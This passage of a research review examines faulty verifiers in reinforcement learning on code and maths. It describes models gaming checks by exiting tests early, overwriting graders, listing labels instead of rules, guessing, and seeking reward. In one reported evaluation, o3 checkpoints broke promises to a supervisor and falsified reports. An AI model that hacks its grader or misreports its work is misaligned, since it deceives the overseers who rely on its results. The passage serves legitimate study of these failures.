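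### Tests that accept wrong programs

Egashira and colleagues designed the faults they studied, and a keyword that guarantees a reward is an extreme fault. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the effect of faults that already exist in a public test suite. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and how to test them before collecting the data.

The original MBPP suite has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass all of them. An extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests or the extra tests as the reward, doing five runs of 400 steps for each. Zhang then scored both versions with extra tests on 292 other problems.

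The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the resulting model was 0.20 points worse on the new problems. The upper confidence bound on this difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set in advance. Throughout training, about 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests.

Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and classed 47.6% as containing genuine bugs. In many other cases the extra tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code. So only about 7% of the rewarded programs were definitely wrong. The 47.6% figure depends on judgment, since it started at 68.8% and fell as Zhang refined the rules.

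The model didn't seem to learn to exploit the weak tests. Untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs, and even on the problem with the most persistent errors, the 55 buggy programs were all different. If a right program and a wrong one both pass, they get the same advantage, so the update doesn't favor the wrong one. In about 12% of groups with a passing program, every passing program was wrong, so only buggy programs were rewarded, but the share of such groups didn't grow during training. It didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, though for one of them the statistical test was too weak to rule out a moderate rise.

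The comparison with "python" suggests a reason. A keyword works on every problem, so every group reinforces the same behavior, while a bug that exploits a gap in one problem's tests is useless on the next. Because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, a general trick should spread much more easily than a collection of unrelated bugs.

Zhang's result offers only limited reassurance, because even correct training didn't improve these models much. Both versions gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on the others. A loss of 0.75 points, which the data can't exclude, would be about a third of the improvement. The models were also small, and the programs were short.

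The faulty tests were easy to find before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count predicted quite well which problems would produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst problems would have removed about half of the false positives.

### Does the kind of error explain the disagreement?

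*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, concludes that most of these disagreements disappear once we separate the kinds of error. Random errors mostly slow learning, errors that a model can learn to trigger cause plateaus or collapse, and other systematic errors lower accuracy gradually or do limited damage.

The kind of error explains the largest contrasts well. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, marking a random half of wrong answers as correct only delayed learning, while a keyword fault that rarely occurred at first could ruin the model. Error rates alone can't explain both results. The kind of error also explains why learning stops when half of the rewards are inverted but continues when half of the labels are wrong.

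The kind of error doesn't explain every result. The error rate still matters within each kind, as the steep drop between 30% and 50% inversion shows. Random errors can be harmful too. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed number of passes with a drift penalty and without clipping, and restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test. Llama's collapse at 30% inversion doesn't fit the division by kind at all.

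It is also hard to tell in advance which errors belong in the category of those a model can trigger, because researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether it will exploit an error. Weak test suites and keyword faults both reward wrong answers consistently, but the review places them in different categories, partly because of how training turned out. Conditional advantage and starting frequency can be used to predict exploitation before training, but Egashira and colleagues tested them only on sums. The studies also don't cover a wide range of models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family.

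## Right answers reached by guessing or by gaming the check

A verifier that judges every answer correctly may still not reward what the designer wants. *Checking the Checkers* notes that if the aim is a model that reasons soundly, a right answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive.

### A question with four options

Suppose a model correctly works out the answer to a four-option multiple-choice question in 20 of 100 rollouts and guesses at random in the other 80. About 20 of those guesses will be right, so the model scores about 40%, and about half of its rewarded rollouts are guesses.

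In a large group, GRPO gives every right answer an advantage of √(0.6/0.4) ≈ +1.22 and every wrong one −0.82, so it reinforces a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning. But only a quarter of guesses are right, so guessing averages 0.25 × 1.22 − 0.75 × 0.82 ≈ −0.31, while reasoning averages +1.22. Training on this question should therefore make guessing rarer, even though it reinforces the guesses that succeed. As a test for sound reasoning, the error-free answer check has no false negatives and a 25% false positive rate, so $J$ is 0.75.

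This reassuring result depends on two assumptions. The first is Wen and colleagues' condition that reasoning succeeds more often than guessing. A weak model fails this condition if its working leads to the right option only 15% of the time. The second is that the guesses stay random. Training usually repeats each question several times, and the right letter doesn't change, so a model that learned to write "C" for this question without any working would earn the reward every time. If it did this for every question, it would get full marks on the training set without learning anything it could use elsewhere.

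### The spurious advantage

Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, divide the success probability $p$ into two parts:

$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

Here $p_r$ is the probability of reaching the right answer by reasoning, and $p_g$ is the probability of getting it some other way when reasoning fails. They call the part of the advantage that comes from the second term the spurious advantage. On a question with $k$ options, $p_g$ is about $1/k$, and the share of right answers that come from reasoning is

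$$\frac{p_r}{p_r+(1-p_r)/k}.$$

If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it can't work out the answer, a quarter of those guesses will be right on average. Reasoning then accounts for 80% of the correct answers from a model that works out half the questions, but only 17% from one that works out 5% of them.

GRPO makes the problem of rewarding lucky guesses worse because it gives rare successes the largest advantages. On a four-option question, random guessing gets four of 16 rollouts right on average. A group with only one right answer has done worse than chance, yet that rollout gets an advantage of +3.87.

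The researchers identify three cases in which the spurious part could be large. The first and most obvious is multiple-choice questions. The second is ordinary mathematics problems whose answers come from a small set, such as the whole numbers from −10 to 10. Of the 7,399 training problems they could classify in the MATH dataset, 56% had answers of this kind. The third is a search agent, a model that looks up information over several turns before answering. Many sequences of searches can end in the right answer, including ones with redundant or failed searches, and a reward based on the final answer is the same for all of them.

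The second case seems much weaker than the 56% suggests. A guess among the 21 whole numbers from −10 to 10 is right less than 5% of the time, and the paper's guess rates average about 1.5% over all the MATH problems. The paper also says that a model drawing at random from the ten most common answers would score 20.6%. That can't be right, because the best single answer, "2", scores only 2.69%, and choosing at random among several answers can't score higher than always giving the best one. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is among the ten, so the random draw would score about 2.1%. A search agent that searches inefficiently isn't necessarily guessing, since it may still find good evidence for its answer.

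### A correction that reweights problems

The proposed remedy, SignBalance, gives every right rollout an advantage of +1. If $n^+$ rollouts are right and $n^-$ are wrong, every wrong one gets $-n^+/n^-$, which keeps the total at zero. For groups of 16:

| Right rollouts | GRPO, right | GRPO, wrong | SignBalance, right | SignBalance, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 | +1 | −0.07 |
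| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1 | −0.33 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +1 | −3.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 | +1 | −15.00 |

In every row of the table, the SignBalance advantages are the GRPO advantages multiplied by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so a guess and a reasoned answer to the same question still get the same advantage. The table therefore doesn't support the claim by Wang, Basu and colleagues that the spurious advantage no longer enters the update. The method only changes how much each question counts, giving less weight to those the model usually gets wrong and more to those it usually gets right. This reduces the influence of groups in which most right answers are guesses, but it also reduces the influence of a hard open-ended problem that the model has just solved properly for the first time.

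They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with each method and tested it on eight sets of mathematics questions:

| Method | Average of eight tests | MATH-500 | SAT-Math | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.0% | 48.4% | 59.4% | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 34.2% | 56.6% | 65.6% | 29.5% |
| DAPO | 36.3% | 55.4% | 71.9% | 36.2% |
| SignBalance | 36.6% | 53.6% | 71.9% | 35.4% |

SignBalance beat GRPO by about six points on SAT-Math and AQuA, which are multiple-choice, but lost by three on MATH-500. All the SAT-Math scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that the test had 64 questions and that SignBalance answered four more correctly. Each run's scores also come from the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests. On Qwen2.5-3B, SignBalance's average gain over GRPO shrank to one point, though it no longer did worse on MATH-500.

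It isn't clear that less reward for guessing caused the gains. Fewer than 1% of the MATH training problems are multiple choice, so GRPO could rarely reward the model for guessing a letter. DAPO, which wasn't designed to address guessing, did about as well. In one of the paper's examples, the GRPO-trained model correctly works out that the largest factor is 18,107 but then chooses the letter for 121. This mistake in matching an answer to its letter may be unrelated to lucky guesses. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't measured whether reasoning improved.

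For search agents, SignBalance averaged 37.8% on six question-answering tests, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1, an existing method that also rewards only the final answer. About 70% of the difference came from one test.

### Passing the check without doing the task

A model can also learn to satisfy the verifier without trying to answer the question, even when the check is exact and deterministic. *Checking the Checkers* describes a logic benchmark that asks for a general rule explaining a set of labelled examples. The checker only tests whether the submitted rule gives the right labels. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. In a training run with such a checker, the reward and the true success rate diverged from about step 250. Formal proof has a similar gap. The proof checker Lean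 establishes that a proof proves the formal statement, but not that the statement matches the intended problem.

Programming tasks offer more direct ways to game the check, because the model's code often runs on the same machine as the tests. A program may be able to end the test process early with the exit code that signals success, or replace the tests with easier ones. The review covers two studies in which the model could overwrite the program that graded it. In the first, by Khalifa and colleagues, hacking became common in two of eight cases under reinforcement learning alone, peaking at 80% to 90% of rollouts. In the second, Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, eventually hacked in 99.9% of its attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. Its early attempts to hack had failed and become rarer before it found a hack that worked.

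A method of overwriting the grader works on every problem, unlike the bugs in Zhang's study, so training can reinforce it as consistently as it reinforces the "python" keyword.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking at Anthropic, in environments the company uses to train its real models. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or by further training on made-up documents, and then applied reinforcement learning. The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the model sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users.

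Reward hacking seems easier to reproduce than the wider misalignment. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated the experiments with open models and found consistent reward hacking but no consistent misalignment across tests. It also found that a penalty for drifting from the reference model didn't stop the hacking, and that models trained with it hacked while their written reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

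When a model has been told how to cheat, its cheating is weak evidence of how often other models would discover how to cheat on their own. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* uses four games that contain loopholes and reports that models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

A model can cheat out of narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests as skipped. It might also have learned more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and gives an example from a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. A user asks for a random odd number, but the model answers 4 because a stray block of data in the prompt mentions a grader that rewards even numbers.

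Reward-seeking is difficult to detect when the verifier is good. If the verifier rewards exactly what the user wants, a model that tries to satisfy the verifier and a model that tries to help the user give the same responses and earn the same rewards. Training with a perfect verifier therefore can't remove reward-seeking.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of it, each on thousands of synthetic documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the RLVR grader gives higher scores to a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, this is reversed. If the compact style appears in 70% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor.

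The documents describe two opposing preferences because one alone would be ambiguous. In preliminary tests, a model that learned what one authority wanted often inferred that the others wanted it too. Stating the preference in the prompt wouldn't work well either, since a model may recognize the statement as a test.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models to please a known authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the authority each time. The researchers also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less in a cheating version of Kimi K2.5, which seemed to have learned the behavior less thoroughly.

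They then applied the method to checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training, though the strength of the trend varied. Gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed comparatively flat. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, since that should have widened every gap.

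The most striking results concern honesty. In one evaluation, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
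| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke promises at close to this 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to do so. It mostly stopped when it believed that the grader valued honesty. A second evaluation, about falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The share of transcripts in which the model openly reasoned about graders was nearly the same for an early and a late checkpoint, at 30% to 32% on the evaluations designed to provoke such reasoning. Counting these remarks would probably not have revealed the change.

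This evidence comes from one training run at one company, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, so it may not hold for RLVR in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. This was a much smaller study, done as a project for a training course, but it suggests that rewards from a verifier don't automatically produce reward-seeking, and that the amount or variety of training may matter.

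### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

To see why, suppose a run has enough compute for 1,000 updates. If they all come from one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times, as often as reward-seeking, the general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick is reinforced at most ten times, while reward-seeking can still be reinforced 1,000 times. Reward-seeking could then dominate even if it was much rarer at the start. In the toy model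 in *Physics of RL*, the variety of environments needed for this grows roughly as a power of reward-seeking's initial rarity.

The argument assumes that what a model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the next. It also applies to good habits such as reading the problem carefully and checking one's work, which are useful in nearly every environment, so variety should favor them too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over these habits only where the grader rewards something other than what the designer wants, or where thinking about the grader helps the model work out what the task requires.

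### What checking the steps gains and costs

There is good evidence that rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. On AIME problems, Wen and colleagues found more correct reasoning after RLVR, even when the base model had 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are hard to guess in one attempt, so a rewarded rollout is much more likely to contain sound reasoning than a rewarded rollout on a four-option question.

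Where guessing is easy, the designer could have a language model read the steps. Such a judge makes mistakes too. Suppose it rejects 16.2% of sound solutions and accepts 33.6% of guesses, which are the error rates of the language-model judge on MATH-500 answers. (Rates for judging steps could be better or worse.) If its mistakes are independent of whether a guess is lucky, the four-option question gives:

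| What earns the reward | Sound reasoning rewarded | Guesses rewarded | $J$ for reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 100% | 25% | 0.75 |
| The judge's approval | 84% | 34% | 0.50 |
| Both | 84% | 8% | 0.75 |
| Both, once guesses always fool the judge | 84% | 25% | 0.59 |

At these rates, adding the judge gains nothing, because it rejects enough sound solutions to cancel the benefit of removing two thirds of the rewarded guesses. A more accurate judge would help, as long as the model didn't learn to fool it. On open-ended problems, where perhaps 1.5% of guesses succeed, the answer check alone has a $J$ of about 0.98, and this judge would lower it to 0.83. The judge could still be worthwhile on some of these problems, because flawed arguments can reach a right answer more often than blind guesses.

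The search-agent results in Wang, Basu and colleagues' paper suggest how much checking steps might help. StepSearch, which rewards individual search steps, scored 19.5% on MuSiQue, a test whose questions require several linked facts, compared with 14.9% for Search-R1. But it scored about two points lower on each of the three single-fact tests, and its overall average was only 0.4 points higher. The two systems differ in more than their rewards, so not all of these differences are due to checking steps.

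The judge's weaknesses matter more once a model trains against it. Process reward models, which score each step of a solution, are the usual way to automate the check. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers trained a model against one with GRPO, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared after they rephrased the responses, so much of the gain had come from wording. In another experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 71% to 31% on GSM8K while training on a process reward model's scores. Many of these models need human-labeled steps for training, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a widely used set, are wrong. A process reward model also becomes less accurate as the policy changes, unless the designer keeps retraining it.

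Trainers can often remove the choices from a multiple-choice question and ask for the answer itself, which prevents most lucky guesses without needing a judge.
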